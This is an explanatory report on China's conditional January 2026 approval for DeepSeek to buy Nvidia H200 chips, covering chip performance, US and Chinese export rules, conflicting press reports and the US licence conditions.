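# China's conditional approval for DeepSeek to buy Nvidia H200 chips, January 2026

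## The H200, DeepSeek and the two permissions a sale needs

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou that develops large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. On 30 January 2026, Reuters reported that regulators in Beijing had approved DeepSeek's purchase of H200 chips from the American chip designer Nvidia, on conditions that officials had yet to settle. Companies use the H200 to train and run AI models. The US government had blocked its sale to China until December 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell it there. Press reports up to November 2026 describe small shipments of H200s to a few Chinese firms and a large stockpile in Hong Kong, but do not name DeepSeek as a recipient.

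### What an AI chip does

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with text. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs text through the model, measures the model's error in predicting each next token (a word or part of a word), works out which way to shift each parameter to reduce that error, and shifts them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the finished model for users, with the parameters fixed. Both training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplying numbers and adding the products, and an AI chip does huge numbers of these operations in parallel.

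A chip also needs to read its memory quickly. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte (8 bits) of memory. To write the next token for a single user, the chip has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from its memory and perform about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. An H200 can fetch 4.8 terabytes a second, so fetching takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's top speed. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore make the chip nearly twice as fast for this user, while even ten times the arithmetic speed would make it hardly any faster.

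Operators use the chip more efficiently by answering many users at once, because a parameter fetched once can serve all of them. But the chip must also store a running record of each conversation, so its memory size limits how many users it can serve at once. Nvidia compared the H200 with the older H100, which has the same arithmetic speed but less memory, and found that the H200 ran a 70-billion-parameter model 1.9 times as fast. The H200 processed 32 requests at a time in the test, and the H100 processed 8. Nvidia chose those settings and labels the results preliminary, but their direction is consistent with the calculations above.

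A chip reads a user's prompt in a stage called prefill and writes the reply in a stage called decode. In prefill, it can process all the prompt's tokens together, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory many times, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Slow memory therefore reduces a chip's performance much less in prefill than in decode, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

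Training resembles prefill on an enormous scale, and it benefits most from raw arithmetic speed. It also takes far more memory, because the computer must store a pending correction and some running averages beside each parameter, bringing the total to about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up. The 70-billion-parameter model then takes up 1.1 terabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of eight H200s before they processed any text. Developers therefore spread training over many chips (tens of thousands for the leading models, according to Epoch AI). These chips must constantly exchange partial results, so slow links between them leave the arithmetic units idle.

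### The H200's figures

Nvidia lists the main version of the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, and links to neighbouring chips that carry 900 gigabytes per second. It also lists a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which developers set half the parameters in each small group to zero and the chip skips the corresponding multiplications. On ordinary, "dense" arithmetic, the H200 reaches about 1,979 trillion operations per second, half the listed speed.

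American export law boils a chip's speed down to one number, total processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls and is usually shortened to BIS, defines it as

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each such step as two operations. In practice, then, one takes the speed on the data sheet and multiplies it by the bit length. BIS wants the dense figure, and where a chip handles several bit lengths the highest product counts. For the H200 that gives 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. (At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, and the product comes out the same.) BIS's main threshold is 4,800, so the H200 exceeds it more than three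 times over. Memory size and bandwidth appear nowhere in the formula, which is why the H100 and the H200 score the same despite the gap in Nvidia's inference test.

The table compares the H200 with two chips that Nvidia made for China, one from its later Blackwell generation, and the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950. Speeds are for dense computation, in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

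| Chip | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | about 15,800 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | about 2,370 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | about 15,800 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | about 54,000 |
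| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | about 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | about 8,000 |

The B300's score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips (the generation of the H800, H20 and H200) do not support natively. Epoch AI lists the B300's peak 4-bit speed as 13,500 trillion operations per second, and multiplying that by the bit length, 4, gives the score of 54,000.

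Nvidia weakened its two China chips in different ways. The H800 kept the full arithmetic speed of the Hopper generation but lost more than half the link speed. For the H20, Nvidia cut arithmetic speed by 85% and left fast links and good memory. The H20 is therefore poor for training but surprisingly decent for decode, because it would read the 70-billion-parameter model from memory in about 17 milliseconds, compared with 15 for the H200. A Chinese lab buying H200s would get both full Hopper arithmetic speed and full link speed, with more memory than either China chip has.

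The H200 has about twice the arithmetic speed of Huawei's chips, though the 950DT roughly matches it on memory. The Huawei figures come from a speech its executive Eric Xu gave a few months before the first of these chips went on sale (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*), and they somewhat overstate what the product delivers. Huawei sells the 950PR in a card called the Atlas 350. According to Tom's Hardware, the card has 112 gigabytes of memory and reaches 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with the 2,000 trillion Xu promised. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second for the same card. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's software is also much more mature, so its customers get closer to the speed on the data sheet.

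Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring more chips together. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes a 1,024-card system for training and running large models, which Huawei Cloud planned to offer in China from 30 September 2026. It also reports that Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027. Xu promised that this generation would have twice the computing power of the 950, which would match the H200's, and the roadmap tabulated by Tom's Hardware gives it twice the H200's memory bandwidth. If Huawei delivers, the H200's advantage per chip will not last long. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of less than 4% of what Nvidia ships.

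The H200 has also fallen further behind Nvidia's own best chips. It was one generation behind when Trump made his announcement, and by late 2026 it is two behind, because Nvidia has since released Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Nvidia's results for the quarter to October 2026 present the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Rubin chips, as its most advanced platform. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, out of total revenue of $115.8 billion. Blackwell Ultra (the B300's family) and Rubin now make up most of what Nvidia produces, but the H200 is still good enough for training a large model.

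### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, after co-founding High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. High-Flyer became DeepSeek's parent company and paid for its research. This is unusual for a lab of its standing, since most of its rivals either belong to a large internet company or rely on venture capital.

DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, which means the company publishes the parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them. A lab that keeps its models private must supply all the computing power its users consume, but other companies can handle much of the inference for DeepSeek's models on their own machines. Xu recalled that Huawei Cloud "worked around the clock" in early 2025 to keep up with DeepSeek's users. DeepSeek still needs chips for training, which other companies can't do for it in the same way.

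DeepSeek became famous outside the AI field in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed close to the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek had reported spending strikingly little on computing for the model R1 was built on. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, at that point the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Investors evidently feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few.

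Xu drew a different lesson. He granted that DeepSeek had found ways to train with much less computing power, but maintained that more advanced AI would still need a massive amount of it, especially in China. Xu has a commercial interest in saying so because he runs a company that sells chips, but the two claims are compatible. A lab that gets more out of each chip than its competitors has good reason to want more chips, which is why the H200 matters to DeepSeek.

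### American controls, 2022 to 2025

The controls on advanced chips began with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) released on 7 October 2022. BIS argued that China was using such chips, and the AI models trained on them, to modernise its armed forces and its surveillance. The rule covered a chip only if it combined high arithmetic speed with links of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by slowing the H100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the modified chip in China as the H800.

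BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the test for links and began requiring a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. To stop designers from avoiding the threshold with smaller chips, it also added performance density, which divides that score by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. Applications to ship to China now faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse them unless the applicant gave strong grounds not to. The presumption also covered companies headquartered in China that wanted the chips elsewhere.

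This ruled out the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the new thresholds. One rule covered chips scoring 2,400 or more at moderate density, and the H20 scores about 2,370. Another covered chips scoring 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20's density is about 2.9. The H200 scores over 15,000, so it could not avoid the limits in the same way.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world. The Trump administration tightened controls on China in April by requiring licences for the H20, and said in May that it would withdraw the worldwide rule. But that summer it agreed to allow H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. China declined to buy the chip, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA can now sell its high-end AI chips*.

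On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and wrote on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China. SiliconANGLE's *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs* (2025) pointed out that this reversed the earlier ban. The deal excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips and gave the US government 25% of the sales. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) called this a surcharge, while Engadget called it a tariff and cited confirmation from the Commerce Department. The label matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Trump did not explain in his post how the government would collect the money.

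Fortune (2025) summarized the arguments on both sides in Washington: the chips could help China compete with the United States in AI, but officials also wanted the world's AI industry to build on American companies' products. Bloomberg reported that Trump decided to allow the sales after weeks of talks with his advisers.

### Washington and Beijing

After Trump's post, BIS still had to change its rules, which it did in January 2026, and a seller must apply for a licence for each export. The regulations on chips of this class require the applicant to state the goods' total processing performance and attach a purchase order, according to the text that CustomsMobile, a site for importers and exporters, checked in August 2026. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order. The order may be conditional on the licence, but a Chinese company must still commit itself on paper before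 BIS will consider the sale.

Any sale also depended on Beijing. Trump said that President Xi Jinping had "responded positively" to his decision, but that was not what Chinese buyers had heard from their government. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) noted that Beijing had told companies not to use American technology, so it was unclear whether any new sales would follow.

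Beijing had reasons to hesitate. Each H200 that a Chinese lab buys may take an order from Huawei or another domestic chipmaker, and labs that rely on Nvidia are exposed if Washington changes its policy again, as it did twice on the H20 in 2025. But Xu conceded that mainland China would trail in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time", and a lab that waits for Huawei to catch up falls behind in the meantime. Approving selected purchases with conditions is one way to balance these concerns. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planner, was reportedly responsible for setting the conditions.

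DeepSeek can lawfully obtain H200 chips in mainland China only if Washington licenses the export and Beijing approves the import. The H20 had already shown that Nvidia could have American permission to sell a chip and still have no customers for it. Washington will not release Blackwell chips, so Beijing's approval would not be enough to bring them in.

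## What Reuters reported on 30 January 2026

Chinese officials changed course on the H200 several times in January 2026 without announcing anything, so most of what outsiders know about that month comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a press conference on 6 January that he did not expect any declaration from Beijing, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*. "If the purchase orders come, it's because they're able to place purchase orders," he said.

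### The customs block

The first reports of the month conflicted. On 7 January The Information, a technology news site, reported that Beijing had told companies to stop buying H200s while it reviewed the import terms. The next day Bloomberg reported that approval could come within the quarter. On 13 January The Information reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university research labs. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) summarises these reports and notes that officials had told companies to buy only when "necessary" but had not defined the word, so officials could relax the rule later.

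The Trump administration formally cleared the H200 for export on 13 January. That week, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents, the firms that clear goods through the border, that the chip could not enter the country. Reuters reported this on 14 January in *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, citing three people briefed on the matter. Officials had also summoned technology companies to meetings on the 13th and told them not to buy the chip unless they had to. One source called the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now", but thought it might change. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was formal or temporary. Reuters could not find out whether it covered existing orders.

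In December, Reuters' sources said Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, which comes to about $54 billion. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

On 15 January, Nikkei Asia described something milder than a ban. Citing two people, it reported that the central government was drafting rules on the total volume of advanced foreign chips that companies could buy, which would allow some sales. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports*, 2026). The same day, Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, published a note titled *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026). On 16 January, the Financial Times reported that suppliers of H200 parts had paused production because Chinese customs had blocked shipments (relayed in Reuters, *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt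 output after China blocks shipments*, 2026). Customs officers probably had no licensed cargo to turn back yet, since the American licence that Nvidia later disclosed dates from February, so the suppliers may have been reacting to the instruction itself. These reports are consistent with each other if Beijing was holding the chips at the border while ministries decided who could buy them and how many.

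Reuters offered three possible motives on 14 January: Beijing might want to keep the market for Chinese chipmakers, might still be considering what restrictions to impose, or might be using the chips as a bargaining tool in its talks with Washington. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators linked the block to the American interception on 20 December of a tanker carrying 1.8 million barrels of Venezuelan oil to China. The day before the seizure, Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, had said that Trump had given China a good opportunity to upgrade its AI sector. By 25 December he thought China might not need the H200. But Jin is an academic, and his change of mind is weak evidence about why customs acted three weeks later.

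### More than 400,000 chips for three companies

By 23 January the official position had softened. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives as *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026), that regulators had given three of China's largest internet companies "in-principle approval" to prepare purchases. The companies were Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. They could now discuss details with the authorities, such as how many chips they needed. Bloomberg thought Beijing was close to formal approval, but its article did not mention DeepSeek.

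Huang arrived in Shanghai the same day for Nvidia's annual staff celebrations. On 28 January, while he was still travelling in China, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the first imports. In an early version of the story, published by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, sources put the total at several hundred thousand chips, mainly for three internet companies that they declined to name. A version from later that day, which TRT World published as *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), cited three sources and named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Two of the sources put the companies' combined total at more than 400,000 chips.

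The fullest version, Reuters' *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*, cited four sources for the approvals. They said that Beijing was attaching conditions, which it had not yet decided, and that other firms were joining a queue for later approvals. A fifth source said that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning them into purchase orders. It's hard to see how a buyer could find the terms too restrictive if nobody had set them. Perhaps officials had shown the companies a draft, or had settled some of the terms and left others open. If the fifth source is right, the approval is considerably less valuable than the headline number implies.

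Other outlets supported the main claim about the large internet companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had issued permits to several Nvidia customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and would probably allow more imports in the following weeks. MLex, a regulatory news service, also reported that the two companies had initial approvals for several hundred thousand chips. Some coverage went further than the evidence, such as Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026), which said that China "began allowing purchases" although Reuters' sources had said that the conditions were undecided.

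### Huang's answer in Taipei

Huang flew to Taipei on 29 January, and reporters at the airport asked him about the story. He called it "fake news" and said Nvidia had received no purchase orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). He said of the Chinese government, "They are still deciding, and we are waiting patiently."

Huang also mentioned a licence, and news agencies disagreed about which government's he meant. In Business Recorder's *Nvidia’s CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, he says that "the actual license for H200 is being finalised" and that he hopes "also the Chinese government would allow Nvidia to sell" the chip. Reuters took the licence to be China's. Wu (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says Chinese govt yet to approve H200 imports*, reported for Bloomberg that he meant the American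 one. Wu's reading fits better, because the word "also" separates the Chinese decision from the licence, and because Washington had not yet granted the licence that Nvidia later disclosed, which it did in February. On both readings, Huang was saying that Beijing had not finished deciding.

Huang's remarks are strong evidence that no sale had taken place, but only moderate evidence against a preliminary approval. He was well placed to know whether Nvidia had orders, but less so to know what a ministry had told ByteDance, since an approval to import goes to the buyer. The companies could have held approvals without ordering, and the fifth source had already said that customers were not placing orders. Huang had also just met Chinese officials and was waiting for their decision, which gave him a reason not to announce it for them.

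Agence France-Presse asked China's Foreign Ministry on the same day to confirm the approvals. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, neither confirmed nor denied them and referred the reporter to the "competent authorities", according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026* (2026).

Some Chinese-language coverage was more optimistic than Huang's words justified. *黄仁勋对H200中国订单获批表示乐观* ("Huang optimistic about approval of H200 orders for China"; 德正, 2026), published by the Chinese service of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, opens by reporting Huang as saying that Beijing will allow the sales. But it later quotes him as hoping for permission and adding that the government still has to decide.

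### The report on DeepSeek

The next day, 30 January, *China conditionally allows DeepSeek to buy Nvidia chips* (Potkin, Reuters) reported that China had given DeepSeek approval to buy H200s, citing two people familiar with the matter. The sources said the industry and commerce ministries had granted approvals to DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and would impose conditions on all four, which officials were still working out. One of the sources said the NDRC, the state planner, was deciding those conditions.

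Reuters's published text contains no number of chips for DeepSeek, no price and no delivery date. Its figure of more than 400,000 chips is the total for the other three companies, so no share of it is DeepSeek's.

Nobody involved confirmed the report. The two ministries, the NDRC and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia did not respond about DeepSeek, so the article used Huang's remarks from the day before, when he said that his company had no such information. Huang was responding to the story about the three internet companies, before the DeepSeek report appeared, so his remarks are not a denial of it.

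Reuters also warned that a purchase by DeepSeek could attract scrutiny in Washington. That week, a House committee chairman had accused Nvidia of helping the lab with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*).

### How firm the approval was

Trivium China titled its 3 February 2026 note on the story *Did Beijing just approve H200 imports for DeepSeek?* The question was reasonable because "approval" can refer to several stages of a purchase. Beijing can agree in principle that a company may buy, then set terms such as the number of chips, their permitted uses and what else the company must purchase. After that, the company can place an order, and finally Nvidia can deliver.

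Reuters' report supports only the claim that China agreed in principle. Its opening sentence says that China had given DeepSeek approval, but also that the conditions were unfinished. DeepSeek could hardly work out the cost of the purchase without knowing how many Chinese chips it might also have to buy. In March, Reuters' *Chinese authorities approve Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales, source says* used a weaker term for the January decision, calling it "preliminary approval" for the four companies.

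There is no sign of an order from DeepSeek in the January reports, and Huang said on 29 January that Nvidia had none from any Chinese customer. The lack of an order also mattered in Washington, because the American licence application requires one, but DeepSeek had good reason to wait until Beijing settled its terms. Lee and Blanchard (2026) reported in May that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s under the licences Washington had granted.

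The evidence that DeepSeek had even the agreement in principle is thinner than the evidence for the three internet companies. Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal and MLex all had their own reports of approvals for some or all of those three, whereas the DeepSeek claim rested on Reuters' two sources. Aaj News' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2026) repeats the Reuters story, so it is not a second confirmation. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Moves Closer to NVIDIA H200 Chips* also relies on Reuters, but its title is more careful, and it also cites Bloomberg's report that Nvidia had no orders from China.

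Still, the claim is plausible. Two days earlier, Reuters' sources had described a queue of further companies, and DeepSeek is an obvious candidate for a government that wants to ration chips among its best model developers. According to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, Beijing was letting a few important developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) buy the chip while limiting imports overall. The claim also fits a July report by The Information, described in Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), that named DeepSeek among the firms China planned to allow a limited number of H200s. If officials were still planning to allow purchases in July, they can't have given final permission in January, but DeepSeek was evidently on their list.

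### The conditions under discussion

Reporters heard about several possible conditions during January. They did not tie any specifically to DeepSeek, but the NDRC was reportedly deciding the terms for all four companies.

Some of the conditions concerned who could buy the chips and for what purpose. Bloomberg reported on 8 January that Beijing would allow commercial use but, for security reasons, bar the chips from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises. DeepSeek belongs to a private hedge fund, so a ban on state-owned buyers would not exclude it. On 13 January, The Information described a narrower rule that allowed purchases only in special cases, which would have been a bigger obstacle. One of Reuters' sources also said officials were discussing exemptions for research and development and for universities. DeepSeek could perhaps have argued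 that training new models was research, although nobody reported that it did.

The most persistent rumour was that buyers of H200s would also have to buy Chinese chips. The Information reported on 7 January that officials were considering such a quota. Reuters reported that the authorities had previously discussed a similar proposal to bundle each H200 purchase with a set ratio of domestic chips. Bloomberg's sources said on 23 January that Beijing would "encourage" companies to buy a certain amount of domestic chips as a condition of approval, but had not set a number.

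Six days later, MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) described a mandatory split of 70% Nvidia products to 30% domestic chips. If the ratio applies to the number of chips, companies buying a total of 400,000 H200s would also need to buy about 171,000 Chinese chips, roughly a ninth of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The H200s would cost $10.8 billion at the price Reuters' sources gave in December, so if the ratio applies to spending instead, the companies would have to spend about $4.6 billion on domestic chips.

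The 70:30 figure is less certain than the general idea of a quota. MLex presented it as a fixed requirement on 29 January, but a day later Reuters' sources said officials were still finalising the conditions. MLex's sources may have known the terms early, or they may have mistaken one option for the decision. Asia Times later described the late-January policy without giving a ratio, saying that companies could buy the H200 but should consider local chips first.

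A quota would ease both of Beijing's main worries about the H200, which are lost orders for Chinese chipmakers and dependence on Washington. It would guarantee the chipmakers some orders and experience with real users, and a company already running some Chinese chips could fall back on them if the American supply stopped. It would do less to address another objection that Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy*, found in Chinese state media and policy commentary: that AI developers would keep writing programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and find it increasingly expensive to leave.

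The burden on DeepSeek would depend on whether it had a use for the Chinese chips. According to Asia Times, commentators in China had suggested using H200s to train models such as DeepSeek's and domestic chips for inference. A lab that did this could use a quota of Huawei chips, but one that wanted hardware only for training would be paying for chips less suited to its needs.

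## The American licence and its conditions

On 13 January 2026, about two weeks before Reuters reported Beijing's approval for DeepSeek, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the presumption of denial it had applied since October 2023 to chips as fast as the H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, BIS and other agencies review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case and can still refuse them. The presumption of denial applies unless the applicant supplies the required certifications or commits to supplying them before export.

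The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. As the law firm Covington noted in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for transfers within China. It also presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre abroad. DeepSeek therefore could not expect permission, for example, to take over H200s from ByteDance or to install its own in Malaysia.

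### Which chips qualify, and how many

A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits, while Nvidia's Blackwell B300 exceeds both. Without the bandwidth limit, a designer could keep processing performance under 21,000, attach much faster memory and sell China a chip better than the H200 at inference.

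The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half the amount American customers have received for use in the United States since the chip's first commercial shipments there. BIS measures both amounts in total processing performance, but every H200 has the same score, so this amounts to counting chips. To export the 400,000 H200s that Beijing had reportedly approved for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 800,000 to American customers. The cap also makes it pointless to design another chip for China alone, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20, because a chip with no American sales would have an export allowance of zero.

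Nvidia must also show that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. The exports must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It may test a sample from each shipment, provided it picks the sample itself. Testing would catch a seller who shipped something faster than the licence allowed, but it can't show where the chips go afterwards.

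### How Washington collects its 25%

The US government uses a tariff to collect the 25% that Trump announced in December. In January he imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). He used Section 232, which lets a president tax imports on national-security grounds, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. The duty applies to chips defined by the same performance thresholds as those in the BIS rule (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

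The United States can collect an import duty on chips sold to China because the chips must pass through the country first. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia outside the United States. Nvidia could once have shipped such chips directly from Asia to a Chinese customer, but the new policy requires them to be tested in a laboratory in the United States and exported from there. They incur the duty when they enter the country for testing. Because the duty is formally a tax on imports, it avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

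If customs officers valued each chip at the $27,000 that Reuters' sources gave in December, the duty would be $6,750 per chip, or about $506 million for an order of 75,000. Nvidia could pay this out of its margin or raise the price, so a buyer such as DeepSeek might bear some of the cost.

The tariff also gave Washington a firmer claim to money from H200 sales than it had with the H20. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress in December 2026 that the company had declined to pay the 15% share of H20 revenue without a legal requirement, and had paid nothing on the small number it shipped. For the H200, Trump considered rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 25%, and Huang told him that 25% would make sales unviable, according to Reuters' account of the testimony, carried in AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Huang may have been bargaining, since Nvidia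 applied for licences anyway.

### What DeepSeek would have to show

The exporter applies for the licence, but much of the evidence has to come from the recipient, as the law firm Fenwick points out. The table sets out DeepSeek's part in the application. The last column is a judgement about DeepSeek's position and is not part of the rule.

| Requirement | What DeepSeek would have to provide | Difficulty |
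|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | A document committing it to a number of chips | Low, once Beijing settles its terms |
| No military use | Grounds for Nvidia to confirm that no military, military-intelligence or weapons user is involved | High |
| Customer checks | A description of how it would keep barred users from reaching the chips remotely | Moderate |
| Remote users | The names of any customers in China, Russia and six other listed places that would rent computing time on the chips | Low, if it keeps the chips for its own use |
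| Model weights | A promise not to pass on models trained on the chips without disclosure or permission | High, if the clause applies to it |
| Physical security | A description of how it guards the data centre | Low |

The bar on military use covers remote access as well as ownership. It also excludes companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods. Nvidia would have to confirm in writing that DeepSeek met these conditions, despite the House chairman's allegation that the Chinese military had used the lab's models. If that statement turned out to be wrong, Nvidia could face legal consequences, a "certification risk" that the law firm ArentFox Schiff warned exporters about in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

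The clause on model weights (a model's parameters) is probably even harder for DeepSeek to meet, because it conflicts with how the company releases its models. It applies when the recipient provides "infrastructure as a service", which ordinarily means renting out computing power. The recipient must not transfer weights trained on the licensed chips to any user not already named in the licence, or without BIS's authorisation. It must also not give barred military users remote access, even indirectly, to anything trained on the chips. DeepSeek could not name in advance everyone who might download its weights.

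It is uncertain whether the clause would apply to DeepSeek. DeepSeek sells access to its models over the internet, and it could argue that customers are buying a model's answers, not renting infrastructure. But in explaining the rule, BIS describes infrastructure as a service as "including AI model training and inference", and producing those answers is inference. If BIS took this broad view, DeepSeek would have to either ask for permission to publish its H200-trained models, keep them private, or train its models on other hardware and use the H200s only to run them. The last option would comply with the clause but give up much of the H200's appeal to a lab short of training hardware.

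Alibaba's experience suggests that the obstacle can be overcome. The clause plainly covers Alibaba because it runs a large cloud business. Alibaba received a licence even though it has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. Perhaps BIS authorised such releases, or Alibaba planned to train its open models on other chips. If DeepSeek could get similar treatment, or show that the clause did not apply to it, the confirmation about military use would become the hardest step.

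Instead of buying H200s, DeepSeek could rent time on them from a licensed cloud company. DeepSeek would have to be named on the list of remote users that the applicant gives BIS, and the restriction on weights would then apply to it as a customer.

### How the licence terms were drafted

The published rule lists what an applicant must certify, but each licence also has its own conditions. Some of the Chinese buyers commented on these before BIS settled them.

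The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee described the process on 2 December 2026, after interviewing Teter behind closed doors. According to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, sent Teter proposed national-security conditions in early 2026. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. He combined their edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies. The committee headed this account with the claim that "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write" the conditions.

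The committees released a 183-page transcript five days later, and press accounts support the main facts. AsiaOne reports that Teter said he had sent the draft to buyers, including all four companies, and asked whether they could comply. According to Evans, Kessler wanted one set of terms for the licences, and the call with the agencies was about which conditions the buyers would accept.

"Helped write" is fair if BIS adopted the companies' edits, but the accounts do not establish how many it adopted. A regulator has an ordinary reason to ask whether buyers can meet its terms, since a licence nobody can comply with is useless. Unusually, the buyers' objections to a national-security measure reached the government through the seller, which wanted the sales to go ahead.

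One dispute concerned how closely buyers should screen their own customers. Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply certain checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold but warned that cloud companies might refuse the terms if they had to examine their smaller users more closely. A high threshold would spare a company like Alibaba from checking many small customers. DeepSeek's main difficulty is instead with publishing models, and nobody is reported to have consulted it.

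Neither Nvidia nor BIS is reported to have answered the committee's account of the drafting. Both had defended the licensing in general terms two weeks earlier. A BIS spokesperson said the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

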